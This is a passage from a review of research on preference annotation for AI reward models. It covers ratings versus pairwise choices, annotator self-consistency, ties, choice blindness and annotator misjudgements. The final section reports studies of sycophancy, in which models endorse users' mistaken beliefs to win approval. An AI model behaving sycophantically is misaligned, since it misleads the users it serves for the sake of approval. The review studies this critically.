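Another follow-up kept the 1–7 scale but showed the two responses together. Preferences implied by these joint ratings differed from those implied by separate ratings on 58% of 500 pairs, about the same rate as between separate ratings and pairwise choices. Bansal and colleagues suggest that annotators attend to different qualities when they see a competing response. If so, seeing one response or two matters more than whether the annotator gives a number. But ordinary inconsistency between rounds of labelling could also produce many mismatches. Comparing the joint ratings with the pairwise choices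 would help distinguish these explanations, but the paper does not report that comparison.

### Do raters and choosers value different things?

Bansal and colleagues also asked some annotators to explain their answers. According to the abstract, people rated denser responses higher but favored accuracy when comparing two responses. The paper's main worked example appears to show the opposite.

The instruction in that example asked for a fill-in-the-blank question about peeling, 15 to 30 words long, that named two people once each. Neither response contained a blank. The shorter one asked who was better at peeling oranges, and the longer one told a small story about two people sharing the juice. Two of three choosers preferred the story, which was the denser response, one of them because the alternative was "kind of boring in comparison". The raters gave the story a 2 and the shorter response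 a 4, complaining that the story broke the word limit and repeated the names.

The full data also show no general preference for dense responses in either format, at least if length and vocabulary are reasonable signs of density. In people's pairwise choices, preferred and rejected responses both averaged 49.5 words and had almost the same number of different words. Ratings did not rise with length. However, Alpaca's responses were all short, so this was a weak test of whether people like long ones.

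A more plausible reading of the example is that people rating a single response compare it with the instructions, while people choosing between two responses look for differences between them. If both responses break the same rule, that rule doesn't help them choose. The explanations fit this account, but they cover only 50 instructions and again come from separate groups of people.

### Which trained model looks better?

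The format also matters when developers test the finished model. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its pairwise choices. For each of 553 new instructions, each reward model picked the best of 64 responses by Alpaca-7B. Human annotators then used both formats to compare the selected responses with those of DaVinci-003, an OpenAI model. The win rate is the share of instructions on which the selected response beat DaVinci-003's, counting a tie as half a win.

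When evaluators chose between pairs of responses, a randomly picked Alpaca response had a win rate of 33.9%. Using the reward model trained on ratings raised this by 5.3 points to 39.2%, and using the one trained on choices raised it by 11.2 points to 45.1%. When evaluators rated responses instead, the ratings-trained model produced the larger gain, 5 points compared with 4.3. Each evaluation format favoured the model trained on feedback in the same format, which Bansal and colleagues call evaluation inconsistency.

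The evidence is much stronger for one half of that claim than for the other. The gap between the systems is 5.9 points under pairwise choice but only 0.7 points under ratings, or about four of the 553 instructions. Each judgment came from one crowd worker. If evaluators tied about as often as the earlier annotators did, the 95% margin of error for the difference between two win rates is about five points. The pairwise gap slightly exceeds that margin, but the ratings gap is far too small to distinguish from zero.

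The claim that the format changes the result depends on the 6.6-point shift in the gap from one evaluation to the other. On the same assumptions, the margin of error for that shift is nearly seven points. This calculation treats every judgment as independent. The true margin could be smaller because both systems answered the same instructions, but the human evaluation alone is still borderline evidence for the claim.

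Further tests with GPT-3.5-Turbo as the evaluator also support this conclusion. The table shows the advantage, in percentage points, of the system trained in the format used for evaluation.

| Test | Evaluator | Choices-trained system's lead under pairwise choice | Ratings-trained system's lead under ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | People | 5.9 | 0.7 |
| A different reward model, RoBERTa-Large | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 3.4 | 5.7 |
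| The same, with ratings converted into pairs | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 2.3 | 4.0 |
| Alpaca fine-tuned on the selected responses | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 1.3 | 1.0 |

All the differences are in the same direction, though those in the last row are small. Both reward models in the third row used the Bradley-Terry loss, so the difference between them must come from the labels, not the training method. However, GPT-3.5-Turbo supplied both the training labels and the evaluations. A reward model trained on its ratings should learn what it tends to rate highly, so some advantage under the same format is unsurprising. A developer who trains and tests with one judge in one format may therefore overestimate the improvement they would see with another judge or format.

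### The same people in both formats

Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, gave both formats to the same annotators, which removed the main weakness of the human comparison. They recruited 33 graduate students and took 720 pairs of responses from Anthropic's preference data, half about helpfulness and half about harmlessness. Each student rated responses from 1 to 5 and, at a different time and in a different order, chose between the same responses in pairs, with "None" as an option. Two students labelled each pair, so the researchers could compare the effect of changing the format with the effect of changing the annotator.

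| What differs between the two labels | Same result | Tie against a preference | Opposite preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person and format (Bansal and colleagues) | 40.6% | 45.0% | 14.2% |
| Format only (Dsouza and Kovatchev) | 60% | 28% | 12% |
| Person only, ratings (Dsouza and Kovatchev) | 54% | 32% | 14% |
| Person only, pairwise choices (Dsouza and Kovatchev) | 59% | 22% | 19% |

In this study, preferences differed at least as much between students as between question formats. Students who switched formats contradicted themselves outright on 12% of pairs, while two students using the same format contradicted each other on 14% to 19%. Agreement measured by weighted kappa was also higher for one student across formats (0.50) than for two students within a format (about 0.4).

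The published figures also imply that when students expressed a preference in both formats, they preferred the same response about four times in five, compared with two times in three for Bansal and colleagues' workers. One would expect more agreement when the same person uses both formats than when different people do, but the students also had an hour of training and judged different material.

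Even the 12% probably overstates the effect of format. Dsouza and Kovatchev did not ask anyone to repeat a task in the same format, so they could not measure how often the students would have changed their answers anyway. If the students were anywhere near as inconsistent as the annotators in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, who repeated only 68.0% of their choices, that inconsistency could explain most of the reversals.

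Dsouza and Kovatchev draw a stronger conclusion, that the formats may measure different things and that the difficulty of an item depends more on the design than on the item itself. They point out that the students mostly disagreed strongly on different pairs in the two formats. The overlap was 0.25, where 1 would mean that the pairs were the same in both. But strong disagreement was rare, at about a tenth of items, and only two people judged each one. Which items showed strong disagreement was therefore partly a matter of chance, and the overlap would be small even if some items really were harder than others. If strong disagreement in one format were unrelated to strong disagreement in the other, the overlap would be only a little over 0.1, so 0.25 suggests that the items do matter.

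The students agreed with each other about as much when they rated responses as when they compared them. Weighted kappa was 0.38 for preferences derived from ratings and 0.40 for direct choices, although developers often choose pairwise comparison in the belief that it produces more agreement. Combining the two sets of labels did not raise overall agreement.

Among experts judging aesthetic quality, by contrast, pairwise comparison produced more agreement than rating did. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) reports correlations between individual experts and the group's ranking of 0.78 to 0.92 with pairwise choices and 0.71 to 0.87 with ratings. The experts used the rating scale differently. Their average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of 1s and 5s ranged from 10% for one expert to 81% for another. Comparison removes such differences in severity, which probably affect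 judgments of taste more than checks of whether a chatbot answered the question.

### When annotators rate first and then choose

Ratings and choices agree most closely in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, where Wang and colleagues had annotators rate both responses and then choose between them in the same task. The difference in helpfulness ratings correlated at 0.90 with the direction and strength of the preference. When annotators strongly preferred one response, they had rated it three or four points higher in 93.4% of cases.

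Several features of the design raised this correlation. Annotators saw both responses while rating them, and someone who had just given a 4 and a 2 would have to contradict themselves to choose the response with the 2. The researchers also averaged several people's labels and discarded outliers. The result shows that ratings and choices can agree closely in a carefully managed project, but not that annotators would have given the same answers if the ratings and choices had been collected independently.

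Even so, annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of the pairs whose responses had the same helpfulness rating. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that comparison separates responses more finely than a five-point scale. That is plausible, since two decent answers can both deserve a 3 while one is slightly better. But the guidelines also told annotators to prefer the shorter response if the two were otherwise tied, so some of these preferences may reflect that rule rather than a perceived difference in quality.

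The dataset also allowed a fairer comparison of reward models, because both kinds of label covered the same prompts and responses. Wang and colleagues trained one model to predict helpfulness ratings and others to predict choices with the Bradley-Terry formula. On RewardBench, the ratings model scored 93.0%. The ordinary Bradley-Terry model, which ignores the strength of a preference, scored 91.5%. A version that used the strength scored 92.7%, with the loss

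$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -m \log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_c)-r_\theta(x,y_r)\big),$$

where $m$ is 1 for a slight preference, 2 for a clear one and 3 for a strong one. A strong preference then has the same effect as three copies of a slight one.

The difference between 93.0% and 92.7% is too small to matter on a benchmark of 2,985 pairs. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format is less important than using all the information in the labels. Discarding the strength of preference hurt the Bradley-Terry model more than the choice of format did. Their early experiments also suggested that converting ratings into preferences works poorly for Bradley-Terry training, so developers who plan to use that method should collect choices directly.

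Training on the ratings first and then on the choices raised the score to 93.7%. This model learned from two sets of labels, so the gain may have come from the different formats or just from more annotation. The natural comparison would have been a model trained on two rounds of ratings of the same responses.

### Are language models easier to distract when they compare?

Comparing responses directly may draw LLM annotators' attention to differences that should not count. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) tested this by changing the style of responses but not their content. The judges were four open models from the Llama and Qwen families, with 3 billion to 72 billion parameters.

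In one experiment, each judge stated its preference between two chatbot responses. The researchers then had another model rewrite the losing response to sound more assertive, more long-winded or more flattering, and told it not to change facts or correct errors. They counted a flip if the judge then preferred the rewritten response. Pairwise choices flipped in about 35% of cases, and preferences based on ratings flipped in about 9%. The difference was similar for all three styles and all four models.

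A low flip rate can mean that a judge ignores style or that its scale is too coarse to register small changes. Suppose a judge scores two responses 6 and 5. A tie does not count as a flip, so the rewrite must raise the lower score by two points to produce one. A pairwise choice between two nearly equal responses can flip after a much smaller change. The gap between 35% and 9% therefore reflects both resistance to distraction and insensitivity to small differences.

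Another experiment helps to separate the two by using prompts with formatting rules that a program can check, such as writing exactly three paragraphs and including certain keywords. When both responses followed every rule, the correct verdict was a tie. Ratings produced a tie in 85% to 93% of these cases. Pairwise judges could also declare a tie, but did so only 2% to 7% of the time, even though their prompt told them to judge only the format.

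Tripathi and colleagues then made some responses break one, two or all three rules. When the style was unchanged, judges usually recognised the better response in both pairwise choices and ratings. When the faulty response was written in an assertive tone, pairwise choices became much less accurate if it broke only one or two rules, while ratings barely changed in accuracy. Judges still detected real faults when giving ratings, so the ratings were not merely insensitive.

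This is good evidence for using ratings when the criterion is explicit and easy to check, but weaker evidence for using them to judge open-ended answers, where tone can be part of quality. The judges also gave their verdicts without writing out any reasoning, and writing it out might have helped them concentrate on the rules.

In contrast, *MENLO* (2025), a study of native-like writing in 47 languages, found that LLM annotators with detailed rubrics were more accurate when they saw two responses than when they scored one at a time. Their accuracy in identifying the preferred response improved by up to 18.0 percentage points, and their grades were also more accurate. Giving the single-response judges examples to learn from closed little of the gap in preference accuracy. How natural a text sounds is a matter of degree, and a competing response gives the judge a reference point, which the formatting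 rules in Tripathi and colleagues' study already provided.

The two formats still give different results in more recent systems. In *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026), a study of models that judge speech, direct comparisons favoured speech with richer content 57% to 85% of the time, while separate scores showed no consistent advantage for it. On individual items, verdicts in the two formats were only weakly correlated, at about 0.14 and 0.10 for the two judges reported. The direct comparisons revealed a preference that did not show up in the scores, but that preference is useful only if the developer wanted richer content.

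### What a tie conceals

Ties account for much of the disagreement between people, as well as between formats. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges*, Casu, Battiato and Cavallaro (2026) had six people compare 120 pairs of responses and kept the five who agreed most. In 63% of the cases where two of those five disagreed, one had called a tie and the other had picked a winner. When both picked a winner, their average kappa was 0.68, equivalent to agreeing on about 84% of pairs if neither response is generally favoured.

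The annotators called a tie 23% of the time. At that rate, random labels would pair a tie with a preference in about 54% of disagreements, so the observed 63% is only about 9 points above chance. The kappa of 0.68 is the stronger result, since it shows that annotators who had a preference usually agreed on which response was better.

Comparisons between people and language models follow a similar pattern. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) compared an LLM annotator with one native speaker each of English, Korean and Chinese, on about 100 pairs of responses per language. When neither called a tie, the model and the speaker picked the same response 88% to 93% of the time. They picked opposite responses in the other 7% to 12% of those cases, so the paper's conclusion that they disagree only about whether to call a tie is slightly too strong.

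People also have different thresholds for calling a tie. Among the experts in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, one never called a tie and another called one on 25.7% of pairs. Experts who called more ties agreed less with the group, which the paper interprets as a sign that too many ties hide real differences. Removing the tie option would force those experts to report the differences they can see, but also to pick a winner when they see no difference.

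Ties are also discarded when ratings are converted into pairs for Bradley-Terry training, because the standard loss cannot use them. In Bansal and colleagues' data, GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings would have produced ties in 57.4% of comparisons.

### Choosing a format

Ratings are better than comparisons when a response can be right or wrong by a stated standard, such as a set of formatting rules. The annotator can then judge the response without seeing another, and an LLM annotator is less likely to reward an assertive tone. Developers also need ratings when they want to know whether a response is good enough, not just better than another. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, the reward model trained on ratings produced scores roughly within the original 0 to 4 scale, so a developer could filter training data with a fixed cut-off. One Bradley-Terry model's scores ranged from about −33 to 3 and were meaningful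 only relative to other responses to the same prompt.

Ratings also become cheaper relative to pairwise comparisons as the number of responses grows. Five responses need five ratings but ten comparisons, or twenty if a language model judges each pair in both orders. At the prices Bansal and colleagues paid, labelling all five responses cost about 3 cents per instruction with ratings and 13 cents with comparisons.

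Pairwise choice suits qualities that are hard to place on a scale, such as the charm of a poem or the naturalness of a sentence, and annotators who use scales differently from one another. It also suits responses of similar quality, if they differ in ways the developer cares about. A developer using an LLM annotator needs to test whether other differences affect its choices, for example by rewriting some losing responses in a more confident style and counting how many then win. Annotators should be able to report ties and how strong their preferences are, because a developer can discard this information later but cannot recover it from a forced choice.

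When the budget allows, annotators can rate two responses side by side and then choose between them, as they did for *HelpSteer2-Preference*. This is a sensible way to collect richer labels, but a poor way to check whether the format affects the answer, because the ratings influence the choice. A better check is to have the same annotators answer in each format on separate occasions and repeat some items in the same format. Developers should also evaluate the finished model in both formats, particularly if the training labels came from only one.

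## Do annotators agree with themselves?

Most preference datasets never show an annotator the same pair twice, so developers rarely find out whether annotators agree with themselves. In a small direct test, ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same response 68% of the time. Larger studies of other judgements suggest that people almost always repeat their choice when one option is clearly better, but are much less consistent when the options are close. A changed answer is hard to interpret, because an annotator with no opinion can leave the same record as one who has a weak opinion or who misread the response.

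### Answers without opinions

Survey researchers have also met this problem. In 1964 the political scientist Converse found that people's answers on several political issues correlated only weakly with the answers they had given months earlier. According to Ghafouri and colleagues' summary of that work, many respondents seemed to have no stable attitude to report. Later researchers suggested that people answer anyway to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Psychologists call such an answer a non-attitude.

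A constructed preference is a judgement that someone forms while answering, based on whatever seems relevant at that moment. In an early demonstration in 1971, Lichtenstein and Slovic found that people chose A over B directly but gave B the higher value on a numerical scale. The difference between a constructed preference and a non-attitude matters for training because only the constructed preference contains some information about what the annotator values. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that an annotator who picks A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference, and that training on it can be defensible.

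People can also be wrong about what they chose, an effect known as choice blindness. In 2005 Johansson, Hall and colleagues asked participants to choose between two faces, then secretly swapped the chosen face for the other one. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and many gave confident reasons for choices they had not made.

### Repeating the comparison

The 68% figure comes from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, in which people compared two answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. Only one of the answers used stored facts about the person. Ten people returned to repeat comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 34 of the 46 comparisons where their first preference had been strong (73.9%) and in 17 of the 29 where it had been slight (58.6%). The researchers then tested their reward model only on strong preferences.

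With so few comparisons, the margin of error is about 11 points on the overall rate and 22 points on the gap between strong and slight preferences. The form offered "about the same" as an option, so some of the 24 changed answers may have been changes to a tie rather than reversals. If participants had answered at random on the second visit and chosen ties as often as people did in the full dataset, they would have picked the same side about 41% of the time. Compared with that baseline, even the slight preferences probably contained some information.

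An agreement rate of 68% sounds worse than it is. Suppose an annotator leans towards one response and picks it 80% of the time. Two of their answers will match with probability

$$0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68.$$

The Bradley-Terry model already treats each choice as probabilistic. If an annotator chooses one response over another 80% of the time, the gap between their scores is about 1.4, and a reward model can learn that gap from enough labels. With a single label per pair, however, one label in five would favor the response the annotator usually rejects.

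Two people who shared this lean, and whose choices varied independently, would also agree 68% of the time, which is between the rates reported by Anthropic (63%) and OpenAI (72.6%). In principle, people with identical tastes could therefore produce about as much disagreement as those datasets contain. But annotators can also differ from one another in lasting ways. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), people labelled techniques of social influence in text on two occasions. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.442 between a person's two sets of labels and about 0.32 between different people, so inconsistency expl ​ained only part of the disagreement.

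Larger retests exist for other kinds of judgement. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two invented patients should receive the only available kidney. They repeated six of the choices in up to ten sessions over two weeks, with 30 people in one study and 82 in another. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024) reports on 200 people who answered the same questionnaires twice, two weeks apart. The table compares the larger kidney study and the questionnaires with the direct retest. The rates are only roughly comparable because some questions had more possible answers than others.

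| Judgement | People | Interval | Same answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better of two chatbot responses | 10 | Three days | 68% |
| Who should get a kidney, clear cases | 82 | Up to two weeks | About 99% |
| Who should get a kidney, contested cases | 82 | Up to two weeks | About 80% |
| General Social Survey questions | 200 | Two weeks | 80% |
| Personality questions | 200 | Two weeks | 58% |
| Choices in economic games | 200 | Two weeks | 53% |

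Boerstler and colleagues found that participants gave their own more frequent answer 86% to 88% of the time in the contested cases. The table converts this into the chance that two of a person's answers to the same case match. Participants changed their answers more often in cases they found difficult. Misclicks are an unlikely explanation, since a pop-up asked participants to confirm each choice and they went back less than 2% of the time. The kidney figures are probably too high for a fair comparison with chatbot responses, because participants saw each case many times and may have remembered it or settled on a rule.

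Unstable answers can still be useful when many are combined. In the personality results, people gave the same answer to only 58% of individual questions, but their overall trait scores, which combine several questions, correlated at 0.88 between the two occasions. Combining answers cancels out random changes and preserves any stable tendency. The same should apply to a reward model that learns from many comparisons, as long as annotators have some overall preference on the kind of choice involved.

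Two other studies are larger than the chatbot retest but test something slightly different. In *InterSocialBench* (2026), people chose how a companion robot should behave, and each answered one item twice. Their top choices matched in 43 of 99 cases. The paper notes that one repeat per person cannot separate inattention from a real change of preference. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), about 500 people rated and ranked four chatbots after talking to all of them. The chatbot with the highest rating was also ranked first in 68.8% of trials, compared with 25% by chance. People rated and ranked the chatbots in the same sitting, so the mismatches show that people can contradict themselves without any time to change their minds.

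### Looking for repeats in existing data

To avoid the cost of a new retest, Ghafouri and colleagues searched two existing datasets for accidental retests, where the same person had rated two similar items. In PRISM, participants scored chatbot responses on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a number from 1 to 100. In PluriHarms, 100 annotators rated how harmful each prompt was from 0 to 100. The researchers used a language model to find prompts with similar meanings, and counted an annotator as inconsistent if their scores for two similar items differed by at least 15 points. Annotators were inconsistent in 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%).

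Both rates count many reasonable answers as inconsistencies. The PluriHarms figure covers only seven pairs of prompts, each rated by up to 100 people, and the researchers judged that in four of those pairs, one prompt was more harmful than the other. In 106 of the 240 cases, the annotator scored the more harmful prompt more than 15 points higher, as the researchers thought they should. On the three pairs that the researchers considered equivalent, scores differed by more than 15 points 29.2% of the time.

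In PRISM, only 65 of the 136 inconsistent cases involved identical responses. In the other 71, the annotator had scored two different texts. The threshold is also a problem. Ghafouri and colleagues set it at 15 points because that is roughly one standard deviation of the differences between an annotator's scores. If those differences follow a bell curve around zero, about a third will exceed one standard deviation however steady the annotators are.

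The paper also reports that a typical PRISM annotator was inconsistent on 56.4% of similar pairs, which is hard to reconcile with 136 out of 683. It is much closer to the 54.9% inconsistency rate that the appendix gives for a pool of 43,933 similar pairs. Most of those pairs are probably different responses to the same prompt, which participants were meant to score differently. Kirk and colleagues explain that PRISM participants saw up to four responses to each opening prompt, which makes up to six pairs per conversation and up to 48,000 across the dataset.

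The cleanest evidence is 44 cases in which the same person gave the same response, from the same model to the same prompt, scores at least 15 points apart. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted these cases into four types.

| Type | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A polite reply to "Hello", scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 |
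| Measurement artefact | 4 | A reply that merely repeated the prompt, scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | A reply agreeing that a good person cannot lead an insurrection, scored 63 and 85 |

These cases show that large reversals happen, but not how often, because the paper does not compare them with the number of identical responses that people scored consistently. Some may also not be retests over time. After the opening turn, PRISM showed two responses from the same model side by side, so if the model produced the same text twice, the participant would have scored both copies on one screen. Asking people which of two responses is better could encourage them to score the two differently even when they are identical.

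The four types describe the content of the exchange more than the annotator's state of mind. Ghafouri and colleagues classified a case as a non-attitude when they could not think of a plausible reason for a preference, so they put all 18 greetings and similar pleasantries in that category. Someone who gave a greeting 10 one time and 100 the next may have had no opinion, but may also have been bored or moved the slider carelessly. They acknowledge that their labels are interpretations and that other researchers might classify borderline cases differently.

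### Does the wording change the judgement?

In one example from the paper, annotators rated the harm of two requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems. One asked for steps to "manually override boron control systems" while ignoring alarms. The other asked for a plan to maximise power by manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. One annotator rated the first request 100 and the second 0, and 24.2% of annotators gave the two requests scores more than 30 points apart.

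Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence of constructed preferences, because the wording changed and the underlying request did not. The average ratings, 79.6 for the first version and 64.7 for the second, give this reading some support, since the wording seems to have pushed people in a consistent direction. But a single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and a non-expert could reasonably think that maximising power output sounds more like engineering than sabotage.

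On a second pair, about reverse-engineering software to find security flaws, 22.2% of annotators rated the two versions very differently, but the averages were almost identical (48.2 and 49.3) because the individual changes cancelled out. If the wording had a general effect, one version would have scored higher overall, so ordinary inconsistency explains the differences at least as well as the wording does. On the third pair, two harmless questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, only 5% of annotators changed their rating by more than 30 points. As in the kidney study, people were more consistent when the answer was obvious.

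### Removing inconsistent annotators

The paper's best-known result is that filtering out inconsistent annotators reverses the majority verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts. This result uses a different definition of inconsistency, which does not involve repeated items at all. For annotator $a$ and a theme $t$ such as privacy or self-harm, it is

$$\text{inconsistency}_{a,t} = \frac{\operatorname{Var}_{a,t}}{\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}^{\text{rand}}_{a}(t)\big]}.$$

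The ratio divides the variance of an annotator's ratings within a theme by the variance expected in a random selection of the same number of that person's ratings. A value well below 1 means that the annotator gives similar ratings to prompts on the same theme.

Rating prompts alike differs from rating them reliably. Someone who rates every privacy prompt 100 gets a zero on this measure, as long as they rate some other prompts differently. Someone who rates a harmless question about school records 10 and a request for a child's address 95 looks inconsistent, but may give the same ratings a month later. The psychiatrist in Jafari and colleagues' study who gave nearly every response a 2 on one factor was highly consistent but did not distinguish much between the responses.

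This also offers another explanation for Ghafouri and colleagues' conclusion that less consistent annotators are more lenient. Annotators with below-average inconsistency rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average, and the correlation between inconsistency and average harm rating was −0.65. An annotator who separates mild prompts from serious ones will give more low ratings, which widens the spread and lowers the average. Strict annotators have less room to vary because many of their ratings are already near 100.

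To measure the effect on majority verdicts, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators per prompt and counted a rating above 50 as a vote for "harmful". Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. If the 18.6% covers both sets of changes, removing the less consistent annotators changed only about 11% of verdicts. Any split between stricter and more lenient people would change verdicts on prompts with ratings near 50, and the experiment did not include a random split for comparison.

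The result shows that the choice of annotators affects contested labels, but not that the filtered labels are better, because there is no independent record of which prompts are harmful. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or reweighting would improve a reward model. Their statistical model also gives little reason to remove particular annotators. After accounting for demographic and psychological traits, only about 11% of the remaining variation in inconsistency was between annotators, while about half was between themes.

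### Could it just be inattention?

Ghafouri and colleagues answer this objection by pointing out that inconsistencies remain among annotators who pass attention checks and give consistent answers on clear items. They add that inconsistency depends on the wording and type of content, which random carelessness would not explain. This second argument is weaker, since people may pay less attention to a greeting than to a political question. They themselves attribute the four measurement artefacts to confusion or careless reading.

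In the kidney study, Boerstler and colleagues discarded every session in which a participant failed an attention check, and the remaining participants were about 99% stable on clear cases. People clicking at random would have been unstable on those cases too. Most of the instability on contested cases must therefore come from the difficulty of the choice, at least among people who were paying attention. It is less certain that the same is true of annotators hurrying through hundreds of chatbot responses.

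Another objection is that existing statistical methods can handle inconsistent labels, because a reward model could include a separate error rate for each annotator or item, and errors should average out across a large dataset. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such models are possible, but argue that a single noise term would combine answers with no preference behind them and answers that depend on the wording. More data will not remove an effect that pushes most people in the same direction. The reactor prompts may be an example of such an effect, but the paper's broader evidence of directional bias relies on the variance measure, so it is not conclusive.

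The paper estimates that repeating 5% of items adds only 5% to the cost of labelling, or $250 on a $5,000 project. However, repeats cannot reveal every problem. An annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will agree with themselves even if the developer wanted them to reward emotional support.

### When someone swaps the choice

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested choice blindness on 50 people recruited online, using pairs of responses from Anthropic's preference data. Each participant chose the better response in 20 pairs and explained half of the choices. For four of these explanations, the page showed only the response the participant had rejected, under the words "You selected this response as the better one". Participants explicitly objected to 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 participants objected to none.

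One participant compared two answers about why Lucifer is called the morning star and chose the one that explained the association with Venus. After the swap, the page showed an answer that called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised its "specific and accurate information".

Only 21.0% of the explanations described the swapped response, while 34.5% described features of the participant's original choice and 35.5% were too vague to match to either. The language models that coded the explanations counted a detection only if the participant explicitly mentioned the swap, so a complaint about the quality of the displayed response did not count. Nine people who had not objected to any swap described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards. The 91% therefore measures how often people failed to report a swap, and some of them had probably noticed something.

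Even if no participant had noticed the swap, that would not show that their original choices were arbitrary. Noticing it requires remembering which response was on which side of a page they can no longer see, which is a different task from judging which response is better. Someone can reject a response because it contains a mistake and then fail to recognise that response a moment later. Participants may also have trusted the website more than their own memory. To test whether the choices were arbitrary, Wu would have had to show participants the same pairs again and check whether they chose the same responses, which the paper lists as future work.

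The swaps also do not corrupt labels in ordinary annotation, where the system records the choice as soon as the annotator makes it. The finding matters more for quality control, because annotators who review their own labels may not notice if a software error has reversed some of them. A sensible written explanation also does not prove that the annotator had that reason when choosing, which is a reason for caution about studies that use such explanations to infer what people value, including Bansal and colleagues' comparison of raters and choosers.

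Some evidence suggests that a swap can influence later preferences. Wu cites research in which people who had accepted a swapped face later favoured it in other choices, and in which reversing people's answers to political questions shifted their voting intentions. This supports the idea that people partly infer their preferences from what they believe they chose. It also makes a reassuring result from Kirk and colleagues harder to interpret. They showed returning PRISM participants the description of ideal AI behaviour that each had written two years earlier, and 92.0% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. Their views may have been that stable, but people may also tend to endorse any reasonable statement presented as their own. Kirk and colleagues could have separated these explanations by asking participants to write a new description before seeing the old one.

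## What do human annotators misjudge?

Annotators can agree with one another, and with their own earlier answers, and still be wrong. They tend to trust a confident tone, miss factual errors that take effort to check, and approve wrong answers when a task is too long or too hard for the time they have. The evidence that they reward agreement with the user is weaker, and the effect of response length varies across datasets.

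Errors that annotators share cannot be detected from agreement rates, and taking the majority of more labels can make these errors more frequent. Suppose a wrong answer is plausible enough that each annotator has a 60% chance of choosing it. The majority of three annotators will then choose it 65% of the time, and the majority of five 68%. If each annotator's chance is 90%, two annotators will agree 82% of the time, well above the 72.6% that OpenAI reported for its InstructGPT contractors.

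### Confident mistakes

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked one group of crowdworkers to mark ten kinds of error in 900 summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Another group gave each text an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most. Factual errors and misrepresentations of the source text lowered it much less.

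People may give accuracy little weight or fail to notice errors, and a second experiment suggests that they often fail to notice them. Hosking and colleagues gave language models hidden instructions to write either cautiously or authoritatively, then personally checked a sample of the outputs. The table shows how many outputs each group judged to contain a factual error, excluding refusals.

| Hidden instruction | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
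|---|---|---|
| Be cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers reported fewer errors as the tone became more confident, while Hosking and colleagues found more in their own labelling. Crowdworkers reported errors at about a fifth of the researchers' rate in text generated with no special instruction, and at less than a tenth in authoritative text. The researchers' rate rose from 20.3% to 24.6%, but their percentages imply samples of only about 50 to 60 outputs for each tone, so the rise amounts to two outputs. It is therefore unclear whether authoritative text contained more errors, but there is no sign that it contained fewer. The researchers acknowledge that their labels are not strictly unbiased.

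The instructions told crowdworkers to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google. But the pay rates suggest that a typical worker spent under three minutes checking two responses for seven kinds of error, which leaves little time for research. This problem was not visible in the agreement scores. In the first experiment, crowdworkers' judgements of factual errors had an AC1 of 0.64, which the paper describes as good.

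Annotators' overall impression of a response also seems to affect how they judge its specific qualities. As an attention check, some pairs included a response written for a different prompt. Crowdworkers correctly marked these responses as irrelevant, but also marked them as less factual, even though answering the wrong question does not make a statement false.

### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is the tendency of a model to seek approval in unwanted ways, for example by endorsing a user's mistaken belief. To find out whether annotators encourage it, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, analysed 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's preference data. GPT-4 compared the two responses in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful and which better matched the user's beliefs. The researchers then fitted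 the model

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i\Big),$$

where $\phi_i$ is 1 if response A has more of feature $i$, −1 if B has more and 0 if they do not differ. The weight $\alpha_i$ measures how much annotators favour that feature when the others are equal. A weight of 0.24, for instance, turns an even choice into a 56% preference.

That is about the largest effect, since no feature changed the probability by more than roughly six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Truthful responses were also more likely to be preferred. However, the link between agreement and preference is a correlation based on GPT-4's descriptions, and agreeable responses may have had other merits that the 23 features missed.

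Sharma and colleagues also tested crowdworkers directly on 266 common misconceptions. The crowdworkers chose between a response that corrected the user and explained why, and one that convincingly endorsed the mistake. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. The test was deliberately difficult. For each misconception, the researchers used the sycophantic response that a reward model scored highest out of 4,096 samples, and the crowdworkers could not look anything up.

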